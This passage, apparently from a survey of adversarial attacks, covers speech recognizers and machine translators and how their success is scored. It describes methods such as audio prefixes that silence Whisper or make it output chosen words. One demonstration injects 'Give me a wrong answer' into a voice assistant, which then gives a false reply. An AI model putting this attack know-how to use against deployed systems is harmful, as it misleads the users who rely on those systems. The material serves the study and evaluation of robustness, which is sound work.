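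Many of the failed attacks came close. The final transcripts were on average 2.3 character edits from the target, which Taori and colleagues report as 89.25% similarity. They calculate this by dividing the number of edits by the length of the original transcript rather than the target. For a ten-character target, dividing 2.3 edits by the target's length would give a similarity of 77%.

They also describe an attacker who receives only a transcript from a voice service. Their attack does not need the model's weights, but it uses the CTC loss, which requires the probability of every token in every frame, so it would not work as described on a service that returns only text.

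### Online translators

Commercial translators return only text, so an attacker has to calculate a score from the translation itself. In *Translate your gibberish*, Chertkov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2023) looked for meaningless seven-letter Russian strings that DeepL, Google and Yandex would translate as real English words. They scored each string using perplexity under the language model GPT-2, which is low for likely text and high for gibberish. A string scored well if its own perplexity was high but its translation's was low. There are about 43 billion possible strings, and the search was limited to 1,000 queries per translator. It repeatedly sampled a batch of strings and shifted its sampling towards letter combinations that scored well.

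Yandex translated "здблоьп" as "hello", and DeepL translated "бысёъгч" as "Quickly". Google translated eleven of its 33 best strings as "Kommersant", the name of a Russian newspaper, and all eleven began with the letter ъ. Chertkov and colleagues acknowledge that these strings are not adversarial examples as such. A meaningless string has no correct translation, so the attack has not replaced a correct translation with a wrong one.

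Finding an adversarial change to a real sentence can be slow when the attack only queries the model. *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023) reports that a word-replacement search against the translation model mBART50 took about 1,905 seconds per sentence, while an attack that prepared its candidates on another model took about 20 seconds.

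In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) also prepare their changes on a substitute model, then send at most five versions of each sentence to the real translator. This lowered Google Translate's BLEU score by 27% from English to French and by 47% from English to Chinese. On Baidu's English-Chinese translator, the search method from the gibberish study lowered the score by 68%, compared with 60% for their method. But it used about 46 queries per sentence and changed the meaning more, according to an automatic measure of similarity.

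### Training the attacker

These searches carry over little from one sentence to the next. Reinforcement learning can instead train a model to attack by rewarding it for changes that make the target fail. In *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2019) trained a network that goes through a sentence from left to right and decides at each word whether to replace it. A second network ends the attempt if the altered sentence no longer matches the reference translation. If the attempt reaches the end of the sentence, the first network receives a reward for the drop in BLEU.

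On Chinese-English translation, this attack lowered the BLEU score of a recurrent model with attention from 40.90 to 31.58, and that of a Transformer from 44.06 to 35.48. Human judges gave the altered sentences about 3.8 out of 5 for keeping their meaning. In one sentence, replacing a suffix with another of the same meaning changed the translation so that the people behind a crime became "the victim". The attack takes its replacement words from the target model's vocabulary and embeddings, so it needs more than queries.

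Trained attackers have since come to need far fewer queries. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that their attacker reduced accuracy on natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) to 2% within 20 queries.

Language models can also rewrite whole texts. Zouhar, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts*, had one revise a text repeatedly, querying a translation system after each revision to see whether the text had become harder to translate. Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, trained a language model to produce a harder text in one step.

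Their model, Llama-3.1-8B, produces several rewrites of each English text. Two translation systems, NLLB and a Helsinki model, translate the rewrites into Italian, and a quality-estimation model called CometKiwi scores the translations without a human reference. The reward is

1.0 × difficulty + 0.8 × meaning + 0.4 × length + 0.7 × grammar,

where the last term merges two separate grammar checks with weights of 0.5 and 0.2. Difficulty is five times the fall in estimated translation quality, limited to between −2 and 2. The training method, GRPO, compares the rewrites of the same text with one another and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

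The meaning term is +0.5 if an automatic similarity score is at least 0.70, and −0.5 otherwise. A rewrite that misses this threshold loses 0.8 points, but a further drop of 0.16 in translation quality makes up for the loss. Zogaj and colleagues had tried rewarding closer similarity, but the model then made only minimal edits.

The table compares the original texts with rewrites by Llama before and after training. The first two rows give the average CometKiwi score (from 0 to 1) for the two systems on texts from two translation competitions. Llama was trained on the 2025 texts but not the 2024 texts. The other rows give ratings from 1 to 100 by ten native German speakers, who judged English texts and NLLB's German translations of them.

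| | Original | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated quality, 2025 texts | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Estimated quality, 2024 texts | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Human rating of the translation | 56.5 | 57.6 | 41.3 |
| Human rating of the English as natural | 67.1 | 64.4 | 60.0 |
| Human rating of the English grammar | 69.8 | 74.8 | 67.1 |

Asking Llama for a harder text had no effect, but training it did. The human ratings are the stronger evidence because the model could have learned to exploit CometKiwi's errors, and because German was not used in training. Scores for the translations fell by 15 points, while scores for the English fell by seven for naturalness and three for grammar, so clumsy English is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

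Feedback from real translations was essential. In another version, the reward came from Sentinel, a model that predicts difficulty from the English text alone. The predicted difficulty rose, but the estimated quality of the actual translations also rose slightly, to 0.66.

With too much training, the model learned a shortcut. After 2,000 steps, it turned a text about Guinness losing its cool into "Guinness gets its mojo whacked", but after 3,000 its output for the same text was little but "high-five" repeated. Zogaj and colleagues therefore used the version from step 2,000.

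### Adversarial or just difficult?

Many of these rewrites change the original far more than an adversarial example is allowed to. One original mocks a celebrity's attempt to "flog poshness to the little people", meaning to sell them luxury. The rewrite has her "slumming it with the common folk", which is a different accusation. The instructions to Llama also suggested idioms, wordplay and ambiguity, which trouble human translators too, and an ambiguous sentence may not have a single correct translation.

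In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example of texts that are only difficult. They followed Sentinel's gradients without querying any translator, and turned a sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting its report into "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today." Estimated translation quality fell from 0.93 to 0.82 on average, but human ratings of the English grammar also fell, from 4.0 to 2.4 out of 5.

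Most of the trained model's rewrites are also better described as difficult texts. They are useful for comparing translation systems that all score well on ordinary tests. But a poor translation of a new, harder sentence does not show that a system is fragile to small changes in the original. Professional translators could help to distinguish difficult text from fragile systems, because if they found the rewrites as easy as the originals, the fault would lie with the systems.

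### When the search finds nothing

A successful query attack shows that an attacker does not need the model's weights to fool it. The model is also vulnerable if its weights are public, because anyone who has them can run the same search.

A failed search, however, is weaker evidence of robustness than a failed gradient attack. Each query tests one input, while a gradient estimates the effect of changing every part of the input at once. Gradients can mislead too, so testers also use query attacks against defences that make gradients useless. But a search may fail because it stopped too early. Taori and colleagues had reached 22% of their targets after 1,000 generations and 35% after 3,000, so a tester who stopped at 1,000 would have recorded as failures more than a third of the attacks that succeeded by 3,000.

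## Speech attacks that work across recordings, models and rooms

The attacks on speech recognizers described so far each change one recording at a time, usually using the recognizer's weights. Someone who wants to disrupt the recognition of live speech doesn't know what the speaker will say next, may not know which recognizer is in use, and has to play the sound aloud in a room. An attack that overcomes one of these obstacles may not overcome the others. For example, one short noise makes a version of the recognizer Whisper output no text for nearly every recording, but has no effect on smaller versions.

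### One noise for many recordings

A universal perturbation is one fixed change that causes failure on many different inputs. To find one, the attacker replaces the loss on a single recording with the average loss over many. If v is a short noise and v ⊕ x is the recording x with v in front of it, the attack minimises

average over recordings x of loss(f(v ⊕ x), target), with max |v| ≤ ε.

Each gradient step uses a small batch of recordings. Adjustments that help on only one recording tend to average out, while those that help on most of them build up. The attacker then tests the noise on recordings not used in the search.

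The first universal perturbations for speech covered the whole utterance and had to start at the same time. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) placed theirs before the speech instead. Whisper is OpenAI's speech recognizer, a Transformer encoder-decoder whose output stops at an end-of-text token. The attack makes this token as probable as possible at the first output step. The noise lasts 0.64 seconds (10,240 samples), and no sample may exceed 2% of the maximum possible amplitude.

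Raina and colleagues trained a separate prefix for each of eight versions of Whisper on 2,864 LibriSpeech recordings, and counted an attack as successful only if the transcript was empty. On 2,939 new recordings, 97.8% to 99.7% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the version. Random noise of the same length never produced an empty transcript. The researchers also checked that Whisper's separate speech detector had not classified the recordings as containing no speech.

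The attack failed mostly on long recordings. On the medium-sized multilingual model, transcripts of the recordings that resisted it averaged 43 words without the prefix, compared with 17 for the rest, and the prefix still cut them to an average of 25. Gradients help explain the difference. The first output token was about 24 times as sensitive to the prefix as to the speech when the attack worked on this model, but more sensitive to the speech when it failed.

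The same prefixes made Whisper produce nothing for at least 92% of recordings from TED talks, BBC broadcasts and volunteers' speech. They were less reliable when the researchers set Whisper to translate into English instead of transcribing. The smallest model still produced nothing for at least 94% of recordings in each of four languages, but the medium model did so for only 11% to 51%.

Whisper's operator chooses between transcription and translation with a special token at the start of the decoder's input. In *Controlling Whisper*, Raina and Gales (2024) assumed an attacker who can change the sound but not this token. They collected the translations that Whisper medium produces in translation mode, then trained an audio prefix to make those translations as probable as possible in transcription mode. They counted an attack as successful if a language detector classified the output as English.

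On French speech, a 0.64-second prefix with the same 2% limit switched 43% of the recordings to English. Raising the limit tenfold switched 62%, and a 5.12-second prefix with a much higher limit of 2.0 switched 98%. An ordinary recording runs from −1 to 1 on this scale, so the highest limit hardly restricted the loudness. Almost every output was either wholly English or wholly French.

An attack can make the model output English without making it translate well. With the strongest prefix, French recordings were translated about as well as in normal translation mode (BLEU scores of 17.5 and 17.4, respectively), but the score for German fell from 18.9 to 13.0. For Russian, the prefix caused 167 translations to begin with "however, it is clear that", a phrase that appeared in only one translation without the attack.

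Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, tried an easier goal than silence. Instead of requiring the end-of-text token at the first step, they maximised

average over the first T output positions t of log P(token t is end-of-text),

so that a transcript could contain a few words before it broke off. They hoped that this would allow a quieter or shorter noise. With the amplitude limit cut to a quarter of the original, they compared the two objectives on two small English-only models:

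| Model | Empty transcripts, original objective | Empty transcripts, relaxed objective |
|---|---|---|
| tiny.en | 80.4% | 97.9% |
| small.en | 94.8% | 22.5% |

The relaxed objective did better on one model and much worse on the other, where Wong and Shen say the training had not converged. Most of their results also come from single runs, so their view that partial suppression is the better attack has little support yet. They have better evidence that the original attack on these models was louder and longer than necessary, since it kept most of its effect at a quarter of the amplitude and with a length of 0.4 seconds.

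### Prefixes that insert or replace words

In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) extended the method from making a model output nothing to making it output chosen words. They trained a separate prefix, between half a second and three seconds long, for each model and goal, and tested it on new LibriSpeech recordings.

| Goal | Measure of success | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a phrase before the speaker's words | Transcript begins with the phrase | 13 | 92% to 100% |
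| Replace the whole transcript | Exact match with a chosen sentence | 8 | 84% to 99.6% |
| Spoil the transcript | Word error rate | 8 | 100% to 181% |

To insert a phrase, the attack sets the target for each recording to the phrase followed by the model's normal transcript. The inserted phrase was "Give me a wrong answer", and the rest of the transcript had an average word error rate of 8% against the normal one. The rate was 10% to 21% on the Whisper models and 1% to 4% on the others.

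The prefix replaces a transcript by making the decoder write the chosen sentence and then the end-of-text token, which stops decoding before the speaker's words appear. All eight models in this test generate text token by token. Liu and colleagues report no such results for the five CTC recognizers in their study. A CTC model does not condition later letters on earlier ones, so a short prefix has less control over what follows.

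Success at the third goal depended heavily on the loss function. Liu and colleagues first trained the prefix to lower the probability of the normal transcript, but the word error rate on Whisper large-v3 was only 16%. When they trained it to push the encoder's output as far as possible from its normal values, the rate rose to 103%. The rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors. An empty transcript scores exactly 100%, so the Whisper results, which are all close to that figure, could reflect missing text as well as wrong text.

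The attacker does not have to synchronise the prefix with the speech. For the loudspeaker tests, Liu and colleagues also added random silences of up to two seconds before and after the noise during training, so that it would work even if the speaker paused. Their own comparison lists earlier attacks that needed no synchronisation either, namely the Whisper prefixes and a 2020 attack on speaker recognition and short commands. They added a wider range of models, the freedom to choose the words, and tests through the air. On four models, inserting a phrase almost never worked with a quarter-second prefix, but it worked at least 93% of the time with a one-second prefix.

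### From one model to another

The attackers who made these prefixes all had the model's weights. An attacker without them can train the noise on a substitute model and hope it also works on the target, but the muting prefixes did not transfer between models. A prefix that Raina and colleagues trained on the smallest multilingual Whisper model silenced no recordings on the three larger ones, and one trained on the medium model had no effect on the smaller ones. Wong and Shen also found no transfer between their two models.

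Raina and colleagues suggested that transfer fails because the end-of-text token has no real sound. A word like "zoo" sounds the same whichever model transcribes it, but each model has to learn its own relation between sound and the end of a text. To test this, they compared the embedding spaces of pairs of models. In most pairs, the token's position relative to ordinary words differed more between the two models than an ordinary word's position did.

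Their own experiments fit this explanation only partly. When they trained prefixes on several models at once, one silenced both tiny.en and base.en on more than 98% of recordings, and another silenced both tiny.en and medium.en on at least 95%. By their measure, neither pair should have shared a prefix. So when a prefix trained on one model fails on a second, that does not prove that no shared prefix exists, because the prefix was optimized only for the first model.

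Attacks on single recordings had a similar history. *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on voice systems, observed that most attempts to transfer optimised audio examples had failed. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) cites a finding that targeted attacks on DeepSpeech2, a recurrent recognizer, did not transfer even to a model that differed only in its random starting point. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) disagreed that differences between models were the main obstacle, and argued that the examples might instead fit DeepSpeech too closely. It pointed to CommanderSong, an attack that used random noise to make its examples more robust. CommanderSong's examples transferred from the open-source recognizer Kaldi to the commercial service iFlytek.

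Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, found much more transfer among newer recognizers that use self-supervised learning. These models first learn from large amounts of speech without transcripts, for instance by predicting hidden parts of a recording, and then train on a smaller transcribed set. Olivier and colleagues computed changes to 85 LibriSpeech recordings using two such models, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, and used a third model to choose the version of each change that generalised best. The added noise had about a thousandth of the speech's power.

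Each attack's score is one minus the word error rate against the target sentence, so a score of 60% can mean that six words in ten matched, even if no transcript matched exactly.

| Models attacked by transfer | Score against the target |
|---|---|
| Six self-supervised models, pretrained on similar audiobook data | 50% to 81% |
| Two self-supervised models, pretrained on other data | 20% and 22% |
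| Four models without self-supervised pretraining | 6% to 7.5% |

All eight self-supervised models also lost the original transcript completely, with word error rates of at least 100%. The other four models had rates of 63% to 91%, so even they offered little protection against an attacker who only wanted to cause errors.

The models in the table differed in more than pretraining, so Olivier and colleagues trained versions of wav2vec 2.0 without it to test whether pretraining was the cause. This time they measured success by characters, a measure on which two unrelated sentences can score up to about 20%. Attacks computed on well-trained pretrained models scored 25% to 47% on other pretrained models but at most about 11% on those trained from scratch. Accuracy does not explain this gap, because a pretrained model fine-tuned on only ten hours of speech was still vulnerable, though it was about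 as accurate as a model of the same size trained from scratch.

Olivier and colleagues propose that self-supervised learning leads different models to rely on similar features of the sound, so a change to those features affects them all. Jin, Su and colleagues (2025) applied a related idea in *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*. They steered perturbations towards low-level features taken from speech representation models, which improved transfer among three modern recognizers.

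### Commercial services and louder noise

In *DUAP*, Sun, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether their attack transferred to services whose weights they could not see. They looked for one fixed noise that would both spoil a transcript and make a speaker-recognition system identify the voice as a chosen person. To spoil transcripts, they trained the noise on Whisper-small with 500 recordings, pushing every transcript towards the same target phrase. They expected this to transfer better than only pushing the output away from the correct words.

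On 150 new recordings, the attack succeeded 84.0% of the time against Tencent's recognizer, 84.2% against Alibaba's and 60.0% against iFlytek's. It succeeded every time against Whisper-small and DeepSpeech2. Success meant a character error rate of at least 50% compared with the original transcript. The services did not have to output the target phrase, and an empty transcript, nonsense or a different sentence would all count.

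The noise was also about five times as powerful as the speech, although Sun and colleagues describe the attack as imperceptible. An automatic quality estimate rated the result 1.63 on a scale from 1 to 5. Sun and colleagues report no test with ordinary noise of the same loudness, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the optimisation and how much from drowning out the words. The results show that one loud noise can disable several commercial recognizers, but they are much weaker evidence that these services are sensitive to small changes.

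Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, found a sharp limit to transfer at a far lower noise level. Their attack uses the first one to four seconds of live speech to disturb the next few, without knowing what the speaker will say. Earlier attacks of this kind used only the sound already heard. This one also transcribes that sound and has the language model Llama 3 predict how the sentence will continue. A second network turns the sound and the text into three seconds of noise with a hundredth of the speech's power.

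In the best setting, the word error rate of wav2vec 2.0 rose from 2% to 35.6%. That setting assumes no delay between hearing the speech and playing the noise, but the calculation took about 0.6 seconds on average. Averaging Xie and colleagues' results over the four listening times gives the following word error rates:

| Attack | No delay | Delay of 0.5 or 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| Network with predicted text | 27.9% | 18.1% |
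| Network with the recognizer's own transcript of the attacked words | 17.9% | 17.1% |
| Same network without text | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| One fixed universal noise | 13.8% | 13.1% |

With a realistic delay, the prediction adds only about 2.5 points to what the network achieves from sound alone. Correct text also helps less than predicted text. Xie and colleagues conclude that the benefit does not depend on an accurate forecast, which makes it hard to attribute the result to knowing the speaker's next words.

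They also ran a gradient attack that had access to the whole recording in advance, and it reached only 17.0% in the setting where the new attack reached 35.6%. As with the translation model mBART50, the attacker with more access did worse, which suggests that the search was weak.

With no delay, noise computed on wav2vec 2.0 raised HuBERT's word error rate from about 2% to between 9% and 19%, and noise computed on HuBERT raised wav2vec 2.0's to between 4% and 12%. Whisper-small's rate stayed within about 1.5 points of its normal 4% with all four variants the researchers tried. This fits Olivier and colleagues' finding that transfer is strongest among self-supervised models. Whisper differs from those models in its training, input format and decoder, so the experiment cannot show which of these protected it, or whether another attack would succeed.

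### Through a loudspeaker and a microphone

Carlini and Wagner's examples failed when played over the air, and Qin and colleagues tested theirs only in simulated rooms. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* reports tests with real devices. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) tested noise meant to protect people's privacy by stopping voice assistants from transcribing their speech. The table lists these tests alongside the indoor GhostPrefix tests.

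| Test | Devices | Distance | Measure of success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Over-the-air White-box Attack* | JBL Go 3 loudspeaker, ThinkPad laptop | Not given | Exact chosen sentence | 0% to 40% |
| GhostPrefix, inserted phrase | JBL Flip 5 loudspeaker, MacBook Pro | 20 cm | Transcript begins with the phrase | 84% to 95% |
| GhostPrefix, replaced transcript | Same | 10 cm | Exact chosen sentence | 85% to 97% |
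| *Whispering Under the Eaves* | Google Assistant, Alexa and Siri | 50 cm | Enough wrong characters | 50% |

The 40% in the first row means that one sound succeeded in four of ten plays. The attack in that row, on wav2vec 2.0, used more than 700 simulated rooms and never succeeded without them. Unexpectedly, adding a penalty for audible noise raised the success rate from 0% to 40%. But the search with the penalty also ran for 11.5 hours instead of one, which may explain the improvement. People could still hear the result as noise.

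In the third row, the attacker's sentence replaced speech that a nearby phone was playing. Liu and colleagues tested this in a quiet office and a studio flat with a loud air conditioner, using two speech recordings that were not used in training. They also tested the attack in a car, with the loudspeaker near the driver's seat and the laptop on the passenger seat. With the car parked, inserting a phrase worked at least 96% of the time. At 40 to 50 miles per hour, inserting a phrase worked 77% to 83% of the time, and replacing the whole transcript worked 73% of the time. The attack also worked during live conversation by five people whose voices were not used in training.

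These are strong results for an exact sentence, but only with the loudspeaker practically next to the laptop. Liu and colleagues shaped the noise to resemble a phone notification or a car horn, and asked 20 people to rate from 1 to 5 how natural these prefixes and real environmental sounds were. The real sounds averaged 4.1 and the prefixes 2.4 to 2.9. The listeners had not been told that an attack was involved, so someone who expected one might notice it more easily.

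In *Whispering Under the Eaves*, background noise generally made the protection less reliable as the loudspeaker moved away. But at 20 cm the noise also caused some transcription errors itself, and these counted as successful protection. A success criterion based on transcription errors can therefore credit an attack with errors that background noise caused. This is much less likely when the transcript has to match a chosen sentence.

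An attack that works when played aloud in a room may still fail on another model. In one GhostPrefix demonstration, a person asked a voice assistant built on Whisper for the capital of the United States while a loudspeaker played the prefix. The assistant's transcript began with "Give me a wrong answer", and it replied that the capital was Albuquerque. Zoom's transcription service, running at the same time, recorded only the real question. Liu and colleagues took this as evidence that the prefix does not sound like a spoken command. The prefix also failed to transfer from the recognizer it was trained on to Zoom's, even with the same sound in the same room.

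## How attacks are scored: meaning, human judgement and benchmarks

An altered sentence exposes a fault in a translation model only if the correct translation should have stayed the same. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an attack that swaps "he's very adversarial" for "he's very friendly". The swap reverses the meaning, so a good translator should produce a different output. If researchers score attacks only by how much the translation changes, this one counts as a success.

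### Scoring both sides of a translation

Michel and colleagues proposed a score that covers both the input and the output. Let x be the original sentence, x′ the altered one, y a human reference translation, and M(x) and M(x′) the model's translations of x and x′. The function s measures the similarity of two texts on a scale from 0 to 1.

```
source similarity = s(x, x′)
target loss       = max{0, [s(y, M(x)) − s(y, M(x′))] / s(y, M(x))}
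success           = source similarity + target loss
```

The target loss is relative because some language pairs are easier to translate than others. A score that falls from 0.6 to 0.3 gives a loss of 0.5, as does one that falls from 0.4 to 0.2. An attack succeeds if the sum is above 1, meaning that it destroyed a larger share of the output's meaning than of the input's.

Michel and colleagues mostly use chrF as the similarity score s. It measures how many short strings of characters two texts share. Below are two of their attacks on an LSTM that translates French into English, both of which swap or repeat letters.

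| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Ils le réinvestissent directement en engageant plus de procès. | C'était en Juillet 1969. |
| Altered | Ilss le réinvestissent dierctement en engagaent plus de procès. | C'étiat en Jiullet 1969. |
| Reference | They plow it right back into filing more troll lawsuits. | This is from July, 1969. |
| Translation of the original | They direct it directly by engaging more cases. | This was in July 1969. |
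| Translation of the altered text | de plus. | This is. in 1969. |
| Source similarity | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Target loss | 0.84 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.65 | 0.54 |

The first result is clear, since a French reader can still follow the sentence and almost nothing is left of the translation. The second is doubtful. A person might well call this attack a success, because a reader would also understand the misspelled date and the translation has lost the month. But the sentence is so short that two swaps remove much of the character overlap, and "This is" happens to match the reference better than "This was".

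Because source similarity and target loss are added together, an attack that halves the source similarity can also pass if the target loss is above 0.5. Michel and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both numbers. For a classifier, the target loss is 0 or 1 because the output is either right or wrong, so almost any change of label would bring the sum above 1. They note that such tasks need a different threshold.

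### Which metric agrees with people

To find out which automatic metric best matches human judgement, Michel and colleagues had people rate 900 pairs of original and altered French sentences, and 1,200 pairs of English reference translations and model outputs. Ratings ran from 0 (completely different, or one sentence is meaningless) to 5 (essentially the same meaning, and both sentences well formed). Two people rated each pair, and a third settled any disagreement. The table gives each metric's correlation with the ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

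| Metric | French inputs | English outputs |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.415 | 0.357 |
| METEOR, which also matches synonyms and word stems | 0.440 | 0.478 |
| chrF | 0.586 | 0.497 |

chrF did best, although its lead over METEOR in English was not statistically significant. Even a correlation of 0.586 accounts for only about a third of the variation in the ratings. That may be enough to compare attacks over many sentences, but not to judge a single one. For letter swaps alone, the correlation on the French side was only 0.383. A further figure is easy to misread: 90% of the French pairs that people rated 4 or 5 had a chrF above 78 out of 100. This doesn't tell us how many pairs above 78 had kept their meaning. Changing "now" to "not" preserves most of a sentence's character strings.

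Michel and colleagues then compared three versions of a gradient attack, each of which changes three words. These are the results for the French-English LSTM with a vocabulary of whole words, on a scale where the threshold is 100:

| Allowed replacements | Source similarity | Target loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 74.29 | 25.59 | 99.88 |
| The ten nearest words in the embedding space | 77.62 | 15.22 | 92.84 |
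| The same word with letters swapped | 86.62 | 23.60 | 110.22 |

The unrestricted attack damaged both the translation and the input the most. Only letter swaps passed consistently across languages and models, and part of their lead comes from the metric. When METEOR replaced chrF, the nearest-word attack scored higher than letter swaps at preserving the Czech and German inputs.

Whether an attack preserves meaning also matters when the altered sentences are used for training. Michel and colleagues trained the LSTM only on altered sentences, paired with the original translations. With unrestricted replacements, many of these translations no longer matched the altered sentences, and the model's chrF score on ordinary French text fell from 55.67 to 53.39. The model also became slightly easier to attack with letter swaps. Training on letter swaps left the score on ordinary text almost unchanged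 at 55.60 and cut the target loss under that attack from 23.60 to 15.72.

### Do published text attacks preserve meaning?

As evidence that Seq2Sick preserves meaning, Cheng and colleagues ran 500 news sentences through an online sentiment classifier before and after the attack, and the result changed for only 2.2%. But sentiment is a small part of what a sentence means. One successful attack on translation changed "A child is splashing in the water" to "A children is unionists in the water". A classifier could easily label both sentences neutral, while a person using Michel and colleagues' scale would probably give the pair a 0. The German output changed from one child to several, as it should, given the altered English.

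Cheng and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is higher for less likely text. On DUC2003, it rose from 102 for the original sentences to 160 for one-keyword attacks and 352 for two-keyword attacks. They concluded that the examples keep their syntactic structure, which is hard to accept when perplexity more than tripled.

In Seq2Sick's summarization examples, the target keywords were "police arrest". The attack put "detectives" and "apprehended" into a sentence about food shortages in North Korea, and "cops cops" into one about Boris Yeltsin's illness. The summaries then mentioned police and arrests. A faithful summary of a text about detectives might do the same, so these examples are weak evidence of an error. Wu and colleagues later found the same problem in many of Seq2Sick's successful attacks on translation.

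The film-review attack by Papernot and colleagues has a different flaw, which is that it produces bad English. A reader can still tell that "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" is negative, so the classifier's new label is a mistake. Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that later work would have to address grammar and make the changes indistinguishable to people. In Deka and colleagues' example, where "really bad" became "really fantastic", the English is fine, but the positive label may now be correct.

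In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested both properties, which they call validity (people still give the text its original label) and naturalness (people believe that a person wrote it). Their 378 participants read original reviews and reviews altered by nine word-replacement attacks to fool Transformer classifiers. Most earlier studies of such attacks asked ten people or fewer, and the HotFlip study asked three.

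Participants recognised 60.3% of the altered reviews as computer-altered. They gave 28.1% of them a different label from the original, and Dyrmishi and colleagues treat this as the share of attacks that changed people's understanding. But participants also disagreed with the label of 11.2% of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for only about 17 of those 28.1 percentage points. Results also varied widely between attacks. People chose the original label for 55.4% of the reviews altered by two of the attacks, barely better than guessing. For a faster version of Alzantot and colleagues' genetic algorithm, the figure was 84.2%, which was not significantly different from the result for unaltered reviews.

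The awkward wording may be partly due to the task. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people tried to fool a classifier by replacing words in film reviews. They succeeded about half the time, and in most comparisons their texts were not significantly more or less natural than the machine-made ones.

Similarity ratings need a baseline too, because a rating below the maximum could reflect the readers' uncertainty as well as the attack. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), crowd workers also rated pairs of identical texts. The researchers suspected that readers struggle to tell whether two long film reviews are identical.

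### How loud is the added noise?

Decibel figures from different studies may not measure the same thing. Carlini and Wagner compared the peak of the noise with the peak of the recording, while Sun and colleagues compared the power of the two. Suppose two noises are added to a one-second recording of 16,000 samples, and both peak at 1,000. One is a click that lasts a single sample, and the other is a hiss in which every sample is either 1,000 or −1,000. They score the same on the peak measure, but the hiss has 16,000 times the power, a difference of 42 dB.

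Neither figure shows whether anyone would hear the noise. *Dompteur* (2021) presents a defence that tries to force attackers to make audible changes. Its developers sensibly used a signal-to-noise ratio averaged over short segments as a stand-in for perceived quality, then confirmed with a listening test that the noise had become audible.

The result of a listening test depends on the question listeners are asked. When Qin and colleagues asked listeners whether an original recording and a masked adversarial example built to survive echoes were identical, they said no 71% of the time. When listeners had to pick out the original, they were correct 89% of the time, although guessing alone would give 50%. Either figure could appear in a summary as the share of people who noticed the attack.

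People can also hear noise and still understand the words. In the listening test for *SirenAttack* (2019), participants recognised 93.5% of ordinary spoken commands and 92% of altered ones. The researchers call the attack stealthy, which is accurate in the sense that nobody heard the attacker's command, but 38.5% of participants found the altered recordings a little noisy and another 10.5% found them noisy.

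*Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) describes a stricter test of whether people can hear the hidden words. Twenty-five people listened to each example and chose from eight possible phrases. For five of the six examples, only one or two people picked the right phrase, no more than expected from guessing.

Who takes part and what they see can also affect the answers. The 25 participants in the study for *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) were colleagues and friends of the researchers. The survey showed a small picture of each recording's waveform, so someone could have noticed a difference by eye.

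Software that predicts human quality ratings is cheaper than a panel of listeners, but its scores can be odd. The network that Sun and colleagues used gave one rival attack an average of 0.85, below the scale's minimum of 1. It also rated their own noise higher (1.63) than a version with less than half the power (1.31). The quieter version may have sounded worse, but confirming that would require listeners. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) also reports that small perturbations can distort such networks' ratings. An attacker who optimises a predicted rating may therefore raise it without improving the sound.

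For music, *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) describes a much larger check. Two hundred volunteers compared 18,000 pairs of original and altered clips, with at least five ratings for each pair. After testing existing audio metrics against these ratings, the researchers concluded that they needed a new one closer to human hearing.

### Common datasets and measures

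The same model can look strong or weak depending on the test data and the measure used. The table lists the datasets and measures that recur in research on these attacks.

| Dataset or measure | What it consists of | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Texts labelled positive or negative | Changes of meaning that leave the overall verdict the same |
| Gigaword | News sentences with headlines | A different headline may also be a fair summary |
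| DUC2003 and DUC2004 | News texts of about 35 words for summarization | Two changed words look like a small edit, even if they change who did what |
| Multi30k | Picture captions of about 12 words | Two changed words are a sixth of the text |
| Common Voice | Volunteers' recordings | Poor microphones, background noise and accents, in an unknown mixture |
| LibriSpeech | Audiobook readings | Failures on conversation, strong accents and noisy rooms |
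| Success rate | Share of inputs on which the attack reached its goal | The size of the change, and whether the correct output changed as well |
| BLEU | Short word sequences shared with a reference | Correct synonyms lose points, while one disastrous word may cost little |
| Word error rate | Wrong, missing and extra words, relative to the reference | Which words were wrong, so that losing "not" costs the same as losing "the" |

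### Typos and translation

Many benchmarks contain only ordinary problems, such as typing errors, accents or background noise, and estimate how often a model fails on them. An attack searches for the worst change within its budget. If one possible change in a million makes a model fail, a test of 1,000 random changes has a 99.9% chance of missing it, but a gradient search may find it quickly. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019), a fixed noise with a peak of 100 succeeded on 65% of recordings, far more often than random noise with the same peak.

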